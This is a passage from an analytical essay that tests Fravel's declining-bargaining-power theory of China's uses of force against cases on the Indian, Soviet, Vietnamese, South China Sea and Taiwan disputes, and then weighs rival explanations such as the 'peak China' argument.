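The border then stayed quiet for almost twenty years. Indian troops remained well back from it, China was preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and neither country occupied the areas that China had vacated after the 1962 war. In 1984 India broke this pattern by setting up a summer observation post at Sumdurong Chu, near the ridge where the 1962 crisis had begun. The Indian army was also planning to occupy high ground close to the McMahon Line, and border talks deadlocked in November 1985. In 1986 the Indian government reported that Chinese soldiers had taken over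 the post after its garrison left for the winter.

Both countries sent several divisions to the area. Many people feared another war, but none broke out. India's foreign minister visited Beijing in June 1987, and both sides withdrew some of their troops that August. Fravel gives three reasons for China's restraint: India had moved forward in only one small area, China could match the troops India sent there, and the Chinese government was much more secure at home than it had been in 1962.

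The comparison with 1962 supports Fravel's theory. India and China confronted each other over the same ridge, but India's advance was smaller and so was China's response. However, his sources for this episode are mostly Indian, so they are a better guide to what India did than to what Beijing was thinking.

### Zhenbao Island, 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, killing thirty-one by Moscow's count. For decades scholars disagreed about which side had started the fighting. Goldstein interviewed eleven Russian and seven Chinese specialists for *Return to Zhenbao Island* (2001) and found a consensus that China had planned the attack, but its reasons for doing so are much less clear.

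Fravel sees the ambush as a response to the growing Soviet army on the border and its more aggressive patrols. Figures in Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) support him. The Soviet Union had 14 divisions near the border in 1965 and between 27 and 34 in 1969. In 1967 it also began to deploy nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles there. China had about 59 divisions, but they were lightly armed and lacked motor transport.

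Gerson also traces how the plan developed. In January 1968 a skirmish on another river island, Qiliqin, killed four Chinese. China's Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces, told commanders in the region to prepare a counterattack for a politically favourable moment. Soviet patrols then became less frequent, and the troops waiting at Qiliqin had no opportunity to attack. The following winter the two sides clashed nine times around Zhenbao, and Soviet guards fired warning shots for the first time. Beijing approved a new plan of attack on 19 February 1969.

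China's first order to prepare came seven months before the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion alarmed Beijing, but the timing weakens the popular idea that China attacked because of it.

Goldstein doubts that the military balance explains the ambush. By his figures, China had 47 divisions near the border against 22 Soviet ones, and the historians he interviewed said Mao believed China had the advantage. He argues that Mao wanted a foreign enemy to unite the country after the worst of the Cultural Revolution. His account is partly compatible with Fravel's, because Goldstein shows that China was ahead in numbers, while Fravel's theory depends on whether its lead was shrinking. Even 22 Soviet divisions would be well above Gerson's figure for 1965, which suggests that the Soviet force had grown.

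The years after the ambush are a more serious problem for Fravel's argument. Between 1969 and 1972 the Soviet Union added 18 to 20 divisions in its Far East, while China added only two near the border. If the number of divisions is the right measure, China's position was declining faster than before, yet Fravel lists no further Chinese use of force on that border. Fravel argues that China's position had stabilised, because it could bring reserves from the south and Soviet patrols had become less assertive. That may well be right, but it relies on a judgement about how the troops behaved instead of a count of them.

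Fear may also have held China back. The two sides fought again on Zhenbao on 15 March, this time probably at Soviet initiative. They clashed several more times along the border in the following months, while Moscow hinted at nuclear strikes. By mid-October China's leaders were so worried about a surprise attack that they left Beijing. Gerson believes that Mao intended the ambush to deter Soviet pressure, but it led to much more of it.

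### The South China Sea

In the 1950s China and South Vietnam each held part of the Paracels, two groups of small islands south of Hainan. In 1959 South Vietnam arrested Chinese fishermen and drove them off several islands in the western group, the Crescent Group. Fravel considers this a clear setback for China, which did nothing because its navy was too weak. Declining bargaining power can therefore lead a state to use force only if it has the means to act.

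The islands became more valuable in the early 1970s, when governments began to look for oil under the South China Sea. The Philippines occupied five islands and reefs in the Spratlys, farther south, in 1970 and 1971. South Vietnam took six in August 1973 and a month later declared eleven of the Spratlys part of one of its provinces. China held nothing in the Spratlys and could not project power that far, so it strengthened its position in the Paracels.

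More Chinese fishermen appeared in the Crescent Group that autumn. In January 1974 a South Vietnamese naval patrol evicted them, both governments sent reinforcements, and two days of fighting left China in control of all the Paracels. Some of the Chinese ships came from a base more than 850 nautical miles away. Fravel infers that Beijing had probably not planned to fight, which makes the battle look more like a quick reaction by a government already worried about its position than a deliberate preventive war.

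The case also makes it hard to separate one dispute from another. Fravel lists the Paracels and the Spratlys separately, but China used force in the Paracels, while most of the losses he cites before 1974 took place in the Spratlys. One exception is that South Vietnamese ships surveyed the waters around the Crescent Group, in the Paracels, in 1973. Chinese leaders may well have thought of the islands as a single problem. But if a loss in one dispute can explain the use of force in another, the theory becomes much harder to disprove.

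China's losses in the Spratlys continued between 1980 and 1988, when Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines occupied fifteen more islands and reefs there while China still had none. Anyone can check this decline by counting which country held what, without knowing what Chinese leaders thought. Admiral Liu Huaqing also complained in his memoirs that China's neighbours had taken almost everything above water. In January 1988 China occupied Fiery Cross Reef, the first of six places it took in three months, and in March it fought Vietnam over Johnson Reef.

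The timing is harder to explain. China had been losing ground in the Spratlys since 1970 but did not act until 1988. Fravel attributes the delay partly to China's navy, which had been unable to patrol so far from home or resupply its ships there. Decline had given China a motive throughout that period, so the navy's improvement explains why China moved in the 1980s and not the 1970s at least as well as the decline does.

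Fravel reaches no firm conclusion about why China occupied Mischief Reef in late 1994. Vietnam had taken five more reefs between 1989 and 1991, and all the claimants were looking for oil, so China may have feared that it was falling behind again. But the few available sources point to bureaucratic politics and the navy's wish for a stronger position in the eastern Spratlys.

### The Vietnamese hilltops

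In 1980, 1981 and 1984, China attacked Vietnamese-held hilltops along the land border. Fravel acknowledges that his theory fails to explain these attacks, because Vietnam was not improving its position in the dispute. China wanted to keep up the pressure on Vietnam and show that it would resist Soviet influence in Southeast Asia, aims similar to those of its 1979 invasion.

He could have excluded the fighting over the hilltops for the same reason he excluded the invasion. He kept it in even though it counts against his theory, so he does not seem to have chosen cases to suit the theory. But it also weakens his comparison between neighbours. Vietnam is one of only three strong neighbours that China fought on land, and the fighting there had little to do with declining bargaining power. That leaves only India and the Soviet Union to support the link between strong neighbours and decline, and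 the evidence on the Soviet Union is contested.

### How much the cases can prove

Outside Taiwan, China used force eleven times. Declining bargaining power is a reasonable explanation for six of them: the 1962 war, Nathu La, Zhenbao, the Paracels, Sumdurong Chu and the 1988 occupations in the Spratlys. It does not explain the three assaults on Vietnamese hilltops, and Mischief Reef is uncertain. Fravel identifies no prior loss that would explain China's expansion in Aksai Chin. He attributes four of the five uses of force over Taiwan to decline, which brings the total to ten of sixteen cases. Fravel claims to explain only "the majority".

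The sixteen cases are not independent of one another. Nine arose in the disputes over Taiwan and the Indian border. Nine of the sixteen took place while Mao was in power, so the pattern may partly reflect his habits rather than those of the Chinese state.

It would also help to know how often China's position declined and it did not fight. Fravel looks at quiet periods as well as violent ones in the disputes he studies closely, but he doesn't list every loss in all twenty-three disputes. China certainly let some losses pass, including the evictions from the Paracels in 1959 and the Mongolian encroachments that *Undesired Outcomes* describes. Even where peace fits the theory, it is hard to interpret. *China's Escalation over the Senkaku Islands* (2016) points out that a state that does not use force usually has several reasons not to, each sufficient on its own.

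In the cases with the best evidence, China was responding to something specific on or near the disputed land, such as a new post, a fence, a patrol or an occupied reef. The rival had often been growing stronger, but that alone did not set off the fighting. India's army, for example, had been expanding for several years before the clash at Nathu La.

It is harder to establish whether China's leaders thought they were losing than whether a rival had moved. Much of the evidence comes from memoirs and official histories that Chinese officers and scholars published decades later, and these usually describe the operations as counterattacks in self-defence. Garver warns that the Chinese sources on 1962 are highly selective and that scholars in China still have to justify the party's decisions about war. Fravel's source for Mao's speech to the Politburo that October is a memoir by Lei Yingfu, the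 general who had reported that only fighting would stop India. The recollections also differ. A Chinese diplomat remembered Mao hoping the war would bring ten years of stability on the border, while in Garver's account Mao told his commanders it would guarantee at least thirty years of peace.

This leaves a danger of circular reasoning. Governments that go to war nearly always say the other side forced them to fight, so a researcher who looks for signs of decline after the fact will usually find some. The risk is smallest for the 1962 war and the Spratlys in 1988, where researchers can count posts and reefs. A stricter test would choose such a measure in advance and record it every year in every dispute before checking when China fought. The result could depend heavily on the measure chosen, as it does for Zhenbao. China's position there worsened both before the ambush and in the three years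 after it if measured by Soviet divisions, yet Fravel records no new Chinese use of force there in those three years. If the measure is Soviet patrols, China's position improved after the ambush, as Fravel's theory requires.

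## Why did China use force over Taiwan in some years and not in others?

Taiwan is the hardest test of Fravel's theory because most of the obvious reasons to fight over it never changed. Unification mattered to the Communist Party in every year after 1949, and Chinese artillery could always reach some of the islands the Nationalists held near the coast. Yet Beijing started major crises only in 1954, 1958 and 1995.

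China also held almost none of the disputed land, so it had little to lose. China's position could get worse only if Taiwan became harder to conquer or its separation began to look permanent, and both depended largely on the United States. When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, President Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet to the Taiwan Strait, and China postponed its planned invasion. Of China's twenty-three disputes, the one over Taiwan has come closest to a direct contest with the United States.

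### 1954: an attempt to stop a treaty

China and the Nationalists were already fighting over the coastal islands in 1952. Fravel regards those clashes as a continuation of the civil war and doesn't attribute them to decline. The first major crisis began on 3 September 1954, when Chinese artillery started shelling Jinmen, the largest of the islands.

By then the United States had been moving closer to Taiwan for more than a year. In 1953 it began delivering many more fighter aircraft, which made it harder for China to control the air over the strait. The two governments also discussed a defence treaty, privately at first and publicly by May 1954. Washington had recently signed similar treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand, and was organising a regional alliance in Southeast Asia. The State Department's *Taiwan Strait Crises*, a short official history,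 also presents the shelling as a response to that alliance and the talk of a treaty.

Chinese leaders feared that a treaty would "legalize" Taiwan's separation from the mainland. Korea and Germany were already divided, and that summer the Geneva Conference divided Vietnam. On 7 July Mao told the Politburo that Taiwan was a long-term problem, but that China had to find a way to prevent the treaty. He thought the party should have raised the liberation of Taiwan with the public about six months earlier, and that more delay would be a serious political mistake. The Politburo approved a propaganda campaign and an attack. The shelling was meant to start in early August, but floods delayed the guns.

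Mao stated the preventive motive fairly clearly when he argued that waiting would leave China worse off. But he wasn't proposing to conquer Taiwan then, because the odds weren't good. He mainly hoped that the shelling would discourage Washington from signing the treaty with Taiwan, but the two governments signed it in December 1954. China did gain some land in 1955, when it seized the Dachen Islands, farther north.

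### 1958: testing the Americans

China then tried diplomacy. Zhou Enlai proposed "peaceful unification" in 1955, and Chinese and American ambassadors began regular talks in Geneva. By the end of 1957 neither effort had produced anything. China suspended the talks when the United States replaced its ambassador with a more junior official.

Meanwhile, American military support for Taiwan kept growing. In March 1957 China learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-armed Matador missiles there. In January 1958 news reports suggested that the United States might explicitly extend its treaty commitment to Jinmen. That month the Chinese air force submitted a plan to move aircraft to the coast opposite Taiwan, and in April two generals submitted a plan to blockade Jinmen with artillery.

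The shelling began on 23 August. Fravel thinks that Mao considered force because China's position had declined, and that he chose the date because he wanted a crisis to rally the country behind the Great Leap Forward. Mao seems to have hesitated over the date. In a letter of 27 July, now in the Wilson Center archive, he told two of his commanders that he had been unable to sleep and thought it better to wait several days and watch events.

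Wu Lengxi, the head of China's official news agency, attended the leadership's meetings during the crisis and described them decades later in *Inside Story of the Decision Making during the Shelling of Jinmen* (Wu 1994). In his account, Mao called the bombardment a probe. It was unclear whether the defence treaty covered Jinmen and Mazu, a nearby island group, and Mao wanted to know whether the Americans would fight for them.

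Fravel cites this memoir as evidence that Mao was testing American resolve. It supports that claim well, but gives less support to the idea that Mao feared he was losing. Mao told his colleagues that the Americans were more afraid of China than China was of them. American troops had landed in Lebanon in July, and he called this an opportunity because Washington seemed unable to cope with two crises at once. This reasoning fits the window-of-opportunity explanation, which Fravel rejects for China's behaviour. The blockade plan predated the landing by almost three months, so the landing can't have been the original motive, but it may well have affected the timing.

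The Hudson Institute offers a simpler explanation, that China would not have shelled the islands if the treaty had covered them. Mao had noticed this gap, but it had existed since 1954, so it can't explain why he waited until 1958. The January reports that Washington might close it fit the timing better. They would also have given him a preventive reason to act, because a probe would be much riskier once the United States had promised to defend Jinmen.

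Mao took care not to attack American forces. China sometimes fired tens of thousands of shells in a day, but when American warships escorted Nationalist supply ships to Jinmen, Chinese gunners had orders to fire only on the Nationalists.

In October 1958, Mao decided to leave Jinmen and Mazu in Nationalist hands. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had called for both sides to renounce force and had criticised the Nationalists for keeping so many troops on the islands. Mao concluded that Washington wanted to give up the islands in exchange for keeping Taiwan separate from China. If the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, withdrew from them, the whole strait would lie between the two governments, and the world might come to accept two Chinas. Leaving him there also meant China could shell the islands whenever it wanted to put pressure on Washington. The decision fits awkwardly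 with Fravel's definition of bargaining power, in which holding more of the disputed land strengthens a claim, because Mao thought that taking the islands would weaken his claim to the rest.

From late October, China shelled Jinmen only on odd-numbered days. Mao admitted this sounded like a joke in military terms, but said he was fighting a political battle.

The shelling did not immediately reduce American support for Taiwan, if that was its purpose. By Mao's count, the United States sent six of its twelve aircraft carriers. The shelling worked better as a test of American support, because Mao came away believing that the Americans would defend Taiwan but were unsure about defending Jinmen. The crisis also led Washington to restrain Chiang in public. The Harvard Crimson (1958) reported that Chiang renounced force as his means of returning to the mainland after talks with Dulles that October.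 Dulles said the United States was "not going to attack or tolerate attacks against the Chinese Communists" in the strait.

### 1962: an invasion that Washington disowned

Chiang's renunciation lasted less than four years. In early 1962, with the mainland weakened by famine, he began to mobilise for an attack. American officials thought his plans were hopeless but avoided rejecting them outright, partly because they feared he would then act alone. By late May Chinese leaders believed the threat was real, and in June they sent five divisions to the coast.

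The American assurance to China in Warsaw on 23 June, which later made it safer for Beijing to fight India, was one of two that Washington gave that week. The evening before, Averell Harriman, the senior State Department official for the Far East, gave the other to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at Harriman's house. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Harriman said the United States had no intention "under existing circumstances" of encouraging or supporting an attack on the mainland, and pointed out that Chiang had agreed not to take offensive action without American consent.

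Chiang had made that promise in notes that accompanied the 1954 defence treaty. Beijing had shelled Jinmen to try to prevent the treaty, but Washington could now use it to restrain Chiang.

Harriman also told Dobrynin, as a warning to China, that the United States could not stand by if the Communists took aggressive action. When Dobrynin asked with some surprise whether it would really help defend the offshore islands, Harriman replied, "Why not?" Deterrence as well as reassurance may therefore have contributed to the peace that followed.

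Fravel counts this crisis as an averted use of force, but it differs from the other Taiwan crises because China faced a possible invasion rather than a gradual weakening of its claim. Moving troops to the coast was an obvious precaution, and State Department officials thought at the time that it was probably defensive. If China had struck first, the attack would have been closer to preemption than to preventive war.

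China didn't fully trust the assurance either. According to the *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* of August 1963, the Chinese ambassador complained that American conduct hardly supported it, and said China had wiped out six of Chiang's commando groups in June alone. But Washington had disavowed a major attack on the mainland, and none came.

China's position improved over the next two decades. After 1963 the United States made no major deliveries of fighter aircraft to Taiwan until the 1990s. In 1972 it pledged to withdraw all its forces from the island, and in 1979 it established diplomatic relations with Beijing. The number of American troops on Taiwan rose after 1965, but China did not respond with force, probably because Taiwan had become a supply base for the war in Vietnam and Beijing did not see the extra troops as a sign of a stronger American commitment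 to the island.

### 1995–96: a visa and ten missiles

In 1982, after a dispute over new fighters for Taiwan, Washington agreed not to increase its arms sales to the island and said it intended to reduce them gradually. Ten years later President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters, the largest arms package since 1979. Beijing regarded this as a violation of American commitments.

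Taiwan was also becoming a democracy, and China's leaders could no longer count on the government there to share their belief in one China. Support for independence rose from 8 percent in 1989 to 27 percent in 1994. President Lee Teng-hui was seeking a seat at the United Nations and wider diplomatic recognition.

Lee also wanted to speak at Cornell University, where he had studied. In April 1995 the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, that a visa for Lee would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. But a research institute funded by Lee's party had hired Washington lobbyists on a $4.5 million contract. In May Congress called for the visa almost unanimously, and President Bill Clinton granted it.

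*Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders 2022), which draws on interviews with 29 former officials and experts from the United States and Taiwan, concludes that the visa triggered the crisis but did not cause it. Chinese leaders saw the visa as the latest in a series of steps towards independence, and as a sign that Washington was abandoning its "one China" policy. President Jiang Zemin at first preferred a diplomatic response, but he was in a weak position against those who wanted a tougher one.

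In July 1995 China fired six ballistic missiles into the sea northeast of Taiwan. It held live-fire exercises in August and practised an amphibious landing in November. In March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election, it fired four more missiles into waters less than 50 miles from two of the island's main ports. Fravel calls this a borderline case because China did not attack anyone, but he includes it because the March tests effectively blockaded the ports.

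Clinton sent two aircraft carriers and their escorts but kept them out of the strait. A senior Chinese official had told the Americans that China did not intend to attack. American intelligence agencies also judged that China was making a show of force, partly because its military could do little more.

China did better with Washington than with Taiwan's voters. *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (Ross 2000) describes the months after the Cornell visit as a renewed negotiation over American policy, in which China made some progress. Clinton reaffirmed the one-China policy in a letter in August and again when he met Jiang in October. Christopher promised that future visits by Taiwan's leaders would be "unofficial, private, and rare", although China had wanted a complete ban.

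China aimed the later exercises mainly at Taiwan's elections. Lee's party lost ground in the legislature in December, but in March he won the presidency with 54 percent of the vote, while the candidate closest to Beijing's position won 15 percent. Many observers thought that China's attacks on Lee had helped him. According to the Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, the crisis also helped lay the groundwork for China's military build-up in the following decades.

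By the end of October 1995 Washington had given China most of the assurances it was going to give, but China held its largest exercises and fired missiles near Taiwan's ports after that. This is evidence against the view that American reassurance is enough to keep the peace. Reassurance probably failed because Washington could promise to limit Lee's visits but had no control over whether he won an election.

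China's losses were also less clear than in the 1950s. It had lost no land, and the military balance had not changed much apart from the F-16s, but the chance that Taiwan would ever agree to unification had declined. Fravel's theory allows for political losses of this kind, particularly when a state's claim is weak. But almost any speech or visit could then qualify as a loss, which makes the theory harder to disprove for Taiwan than for a border where researchers can count military posts.

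### 1999 and 2002: two crises that didn't happen

In July 1999 Lee told a German broadcaster that Taiwan and the mainland had "a special state-to-state relationship" and that Taiwan therefore had no need to declare independence. China's military newspaper responded with threats. The State Department quickly restated the one-China policy, and on 18 July Clinton repeated it to Jiang in a half-hour phone call. Clinton then sent one envoy to Beijing and another to Taipei with the same message.

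Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian, caused similar alarm in August 2002 when he described "one country on each side" of the strait. Within four days a White House spokesperson said the United States did not support Taiwan's independence. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage repeated this in Beijing later that month. In December 2003 President George W. Bush went further and said he opposed any unilateral attempt by either side to change the status quo. China did not use force on any of these occasions.

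The years when China did not use force matter as much to Fravel's argument as the years when it did. If declining bargaining power leads China to use force, stopping the decline should prevent it. 1995 and 1999 are especially useful to compare because Lee, Jiang and Clinton were in office in both years, and Lee's 1999 statement was at least as provocative as his 1995 trip to Cornell. The American government let Lee make his case in the United States in 1995, but distanced itself from him within days of his 1999 statement.

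But deterrence or patience could explain China's restraint even if American reassurance had no effect. China had learned in 1996 that missile tests could lead the United States to send carriers and might even help the candidate it opposed. Lee was also in his last year as president, so Beijing could wait for his successor.

China's threats may also have helped bring about that American reassurance by prompting Washington to restrain Taipei. The National Defense University's *China's Forbearance Has Limits* finds that Beijing used systematic warnings to deter its opponents in 1999 and 2003–04, as it had in 1995–96. Fravel quotes no Chinese leader saying that Beijing had planned to use force and then changed its mind. He infers this from the order of events, so Beijing may never have planned to attack.

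One later trend supports his emphasis on Washington. Gunness and Saunders find that since the 1990s, people in Taiwan have come to identify more strongly as Taiwanese and become less interested in unification. If changes in Taiwan alone were enough to make Beijing use force, it should have done so again in the decade after 1996. It didn't, though its large exercises since 2022 may be a different case.

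### What Washington could promise

China used force over Taiwan mostly to send messages, so it could stop whenever it thought Washington had understood. Whiting's *China's Use of Force, 1950-96, and Taiwan* finds that China was similarly cautious in eight military engagements involving the United States, the Soviet Union or their proxies, taking risks but managing them closely enough to avoid defeat or escalation. China had little choice but to be cautious over Taiwan, since it could not have conquered the island in any of the three crises.

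In 1962, 1999 and 2002, Washington reassured Beijing about something specific that Taiwan's leader had said or was preparing to do. Washington could disown it in a few sentences without giving up much. Taiwan depended on American arms and protection, so its leaders had to take Washington's disapproval seriously, and Beijing could soon see whether they went ahead anyway.

Washington could not reassure China about military power so easily. In 1954 it could have reassured Beijing convincingly only by abandoning a treaty it wanted. Its promise to limit arms sales lasted ten years, until the F-16 sale, and Beijing had no way to hold a later president to it. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described. Promises about political acts can fail too. Christopher's assurance to Qian about Lee's visa lasted only a month. But Washington could refuse the next visa, whereas it had no practical way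 to take back fighter aircraft once Taiwan had them.

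## What else could explain China's uses of force?

Two years before Fravel's article on the use of force appeared, Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, made a similar argument in *Windows and War* (2006). He argued that Chinese leaders judge long-term trends and may use force, even when doing so would seriously harm China, because they expect their situation to get worse if they wait. Fravel notes that Christensen's theory concerns China's overall position in the international system, while his own concerns its bargaining power in a particular dispute. The difference matters for AI because an American lead could worsen China's overall position without changing anything at a disputed border.

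In many cases both kinds of decline happened together. In 1954 a treaty between the United States and Taiwan threatened to weaken China's claim to the island and to extend the ring of American alliances around China. In 1962 India was occupying disputed land while China was recovering from famine, quarrelling with Moscow and preparing for an invasion from Taiwan. Neither case shows which kind of decline mattered more.

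Episodes in which a dispute was going one way and China's wider fortunes another make better tests.

| Episode | China's position in the dispute | China's overall position | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border with Vietnam, 1980–84 | Steady | Under pressure from Soviet influence in Southeast Asia | Attacked hilltops |
| Spratly Islands, 1988 | Worsening, as neighbours took more reefs | Improving, as the economy grew and tension with Moscow eased | Occupied six reefs and islets |
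| Borders with the Soviet Union and Laos, 1989–91 | Steady | Worse, because of Western sanctions | Compromised |
| Taiwan, 1995–96 | Worsening, as support for independence grew | Improving, as the economy grew and the Soviet threat was gone | Fired missiles into nearby waters |

Only the attacks on Vietnam fit the broader theory better than Fravel's. The shelling of Jinmen in 1958 probably favours Fravel's, because Mao evidently thought that the communist world was gaining on its rivals even as American support for Taiwan grew. In November 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, he told a gathering of communist parties in Moscow that the east wind was prevailing over the west wind.

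The table relies on rough judgements about China's overall position, which its leaders may have judged differently. In 1995, for example, they may have taken American support for Taiwan as a sign that Washington meant to hold China back everywhere. If every serious loss in a dispute also counts as a loss of overall position, no case can separate the two theories. The broader theory can also cover wars that Fravel leaves out because China was not fighting for territory, such as its entry into the Korean War in 1950 and its invasion of Vietnam in 1979.

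Fravel gives two examples of other countries that went to war because their position in a particular dispute was weakening. Pakistan attacked India over Kashmir in 1965, when India's modernisation of its army was about to shift the local balance against Pakistan. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, six days after the Greek junta ordered a coup that installed a president who favoured union with Greece. Fravel discusses both cases only briefly, but they suggest that the pattern is not unique to China or Mao.

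### Is a peaking China more dangerous?

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, and the historian Hal Brands have made the best-known argument that a decline in China's overall prospects could lead to war. Brands and Beckley (2021) argue in *China Is a Declining Power* that China's relative power is peaking and will soon start to fade. They think the common worry about a "Thucydides Trap", Graham Allison's term for the danger that arises when a rising power threatens to overtake the leading one, misdiagnoses the problem. Brands said in The Wire China's *Hal Brands On Navigating America's Danger Zone With China* (2022) that ambitious states become most dangerous when they start to worry that the future will be worse than the present.

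In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley bases this claim on earlier great powers. He finds nearly a dozen in the past 150 years whose economies grew by at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade or more, and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. None quietly accepted slower growth. In the late nineteenth century the United States responded by raising tariffs, building a large navy and annexing territory overseas. Russia sent 170,000 troops into Korea and Manchuria.

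Beckley (2023), in *The Dangers of Peak China*, explains why a slowdown might have this effect. After a long boom, a country still has the armed forces the boom paid for, but its leaders can no longer count on time to solve their problems. Economic reform would hurt powerful groups at home, while expansion abroad could bring new markets and resources and may rally the public. Beckley considers the risk highest when foreign markets are closing and the state controls much of the economy, and he thinks both conditions apply to China.

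By his figures, China's annual growth fell from 15 percent in 2007 to 6 percent in 2019, and over the next thirty years the country will lose 200 million workers and gain 200 million elderly people. As growth slowed, China greatly increased its overseas lending, built warships faster than any country had since the Second World War, and militarised reefs in the South China Sea.

This theory can't replace Fravel's as an explanation of the sixteen uses of force on his list, because all of them came before the slowdown. China's economy was growing fast when it moved into the Spratlys in 1988 and when it fired missiles near Taiwan in 1995. The theory is a forecast of how China will behave now, and the older record gives some reason to doubt it, since Beijing mostly offered its neighbours concessions when it was in serious trouble after the Great Leap Forward and after Tiananmen.

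Beckley's historical evidence also supports a weaker claim than it may seem to. He counts Japan as expanding after its boom ended in the 1970s because it invested heavily abroad and began to patrol sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. That is very different from what Japan did in the 1930s. He reports that every state-dominated economy that faced closing markets turned to military coercion or conquest, but he names only five: imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. Because he chose countries whose growth had slowed, his cases also cannot show whether those countries would have expanded less if they had kept growing. China, for example, might have built a large navy in the 2010s simply because it could finally afford one.

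Another problem is that slower growth doesn't mean China has peaked. Asia Society's *The Delusion of Peak China* argues that a country can pass its economic peak while its military and diplomatic influence still grows. That seems to be true of China's armed forces. A July commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) found that they had closed the gap with the United States in several important capabilities. Some still defend the idea of a peak. *Is America in Decline and China Rising?* (2026), a May opinion column in the Miami Herald, returns to its author's prediction of a "Chinese decade" rather than a Chinese century.

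The theory also requires China's leaders to believe that time is against them. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* finds no public evidence that they do. In March 2024 Xi Jinping told American business executives that China had not collapsed because of the "China Collapse Theory" and would not peak because of the "China Peak Theory". Chinese officials and experts told the article's author in private that they believed the West was in relative decline. Chinese specialists on the United States disagree about how far that decline has gone, and some of the best known warn against underestimating American resilience. Chinese analysts were still predicting worsening American divisions in 2026, according to a later article in China Leadership Monitor.

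Xi would be unlikely to admit that China had peaked, so his public confidence is weak evidence. The private conversations are better evidence, though officials may be just as guarded with an American visitor. Beckley cites government documents and statements by officials that link China's expansion partly to its economic troubles. But leaders can worry about the economy and still expect China to be stronger in twenty years. Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* suggests that Chinese leaders may see the United States as the declining power, and may interpret increased American naval patrols near China as an attempt to stop a challenger before it is too late.

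Brands and Beckley's two main historical examples are Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. In a review for Responsible Statecraft (2022), Andrew Latham considers both analogies suspect. One important difference from China is the speed of the decline. German generals in 1914 feared an expansion of the Russian army due to finish within about three years. Japan in 1941 had just lost its main supply of oil to an American embargo and could count its remaining reserves in months. An ageing population weakens a country over decades, and in Powell's model of preventive war, such a gradual loss gives a state no reason to fight. A sudden cut-off from something China cannot replace would be much closer to Japan's situation.

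Finally, a country that is about to get weaker has little reason to start a war it would lose. Asia Times' *The overstated danger of a peaking China* (2022) points out that the closing-window argument only works if Beijing thinks it could win a war today but not in ten years. It argues that American alliances in Asia are already strong enough that China would probably lose a war now. The worked example of preventive war, in which holding the territory forever was worth 10, supports this point if the cost of war is high. If fighting cost the declining state 4 and it had less than a 40 percent chance of winning, it would expect to lose more than it gained from war, however much worse its chances would be later. But this objection applies to an invasion, not to more limited uses of force. China shelled Jinmen in 1954 and 1958 only to send a message, with no hope of taking Taiwan.

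### Did China attack when it saw an opening?

According to some theories, states use force when their position suddenly improves, for example because a rival is fighting another war or has lost an ally. Fravel rejects this explanation for China. He argues that it could apply only to disputes in which China faced a clearly stronger opponent, either the Soviet Union or an American-backed Taiwan. But in 1969 China attacked Soviet border guards while Soviet forces nearby were growing, and it did not become more aggressive over Taiwan when the United States was tied down in Iraq after 2003.

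The 1962 war with India is a weaker example of an opening than its timing suggests. It began during the Cuban missile crisis, when both superpowers were busy, but the Chinese general staff had issued an advance order for the campaign on 8 October, six days before an American spy plane photographed the missiles in Cuba.

A better example is the seizure of the Crescent Group in January 1974. American troops had left South Vietnam the previous year, and its government was fighting for survival against the North. Fravel's reply doesn't apply to this case, because South Vietnam was not stronger than China. But the long distance some of China's ships had to travel supports his argument, because a government planning to exploit the American withdrawal would probably have moved them closer beforehand. Even so, the withdrawal made it less risky for China to send the ships.

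Offensive realism, a theory developed by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, holds that great powers seek as much power as they can get because they can never be sure what other states intend. A country with a large military advantage should therefore take disputed land whenever the likely losses are acceptable. The theory has some support at sea, where China took islands in the Paracels and reefs in the Spratlys only once its navy could reach them.

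Fravel replies that the navy gave China the means to act, but that it acted only when its claims were weakening. He adds that China occupied no more of the Spratlys between 1994 and the time he was writing, although its fleet improved greatly. On land, China had an enormous advantage over Burma and Kazakhstan but gave both of them territory. An offensive realist could answer that this territory wasn't worth a war and that China was saving its strength for more valuable targets. That may be true, but a theory that explains both attacks and decades of waiting is little help in predicting when China will attack.

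### Was China protecting its reputation?

China has had more territorial disputes than any other state since the Second World War, so it has reason to look tough. If it gives way to one neighbour, the others may demand more. *What Will Drive China to War?*, a 2021 article by Brands and Beckley, describes China as willing to fight even a costly war to teach its enemy and any onlookers a lesson.

Some of what Mao said fits this explanation. According to General Lei Yingfu, Mao believed that the United States and Taiwan had come to think China was "weak and easily bullied" because it had not attacked the coastal islands after 1954. Chinese leaders had a similar worry about India in 1962.

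But both examples concern what one opponent thought of China. Fravel's theory already includes that motive, because he expects a state that is losing ground to use force to show its resolve. The rival explanation is that China fights in one dispute to intimidate its opponents in all the others. If that were its main concern, it should have avoided concessions when many neighbours were watching. Instead, it made concessions to one country after another in the early 1960s, and reached agreements with Mongolia and Pakistan within weeks of defeating India. Beijing may have felt able to make those two agreements because it had just shown its strength, but the victory can't explain its concessions to Burma and Nepal, which came more than two years before the war.

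China might also use force in a territorial dispute to put pressure on a rival over something else. Fravel accepts this explanation for the attacks on the Vietnamese hilltops, and as an additional motive for the ambush on Zhenbao Island. He doesn't think it fits India, because the border was the main reason the two countries were rivals in the first place. He also points out that if China had wanted to use territorial disputes to protest against American containment, it could have attacked Taiwan or Japan far more often before relations with Washington improved in the 1970s. (Ketian Zhang's more recent work on Chinese coercion weighs the need for a reputation for resolve against the economic cost.)

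### Did leaders fight to distract or mobilise the public?

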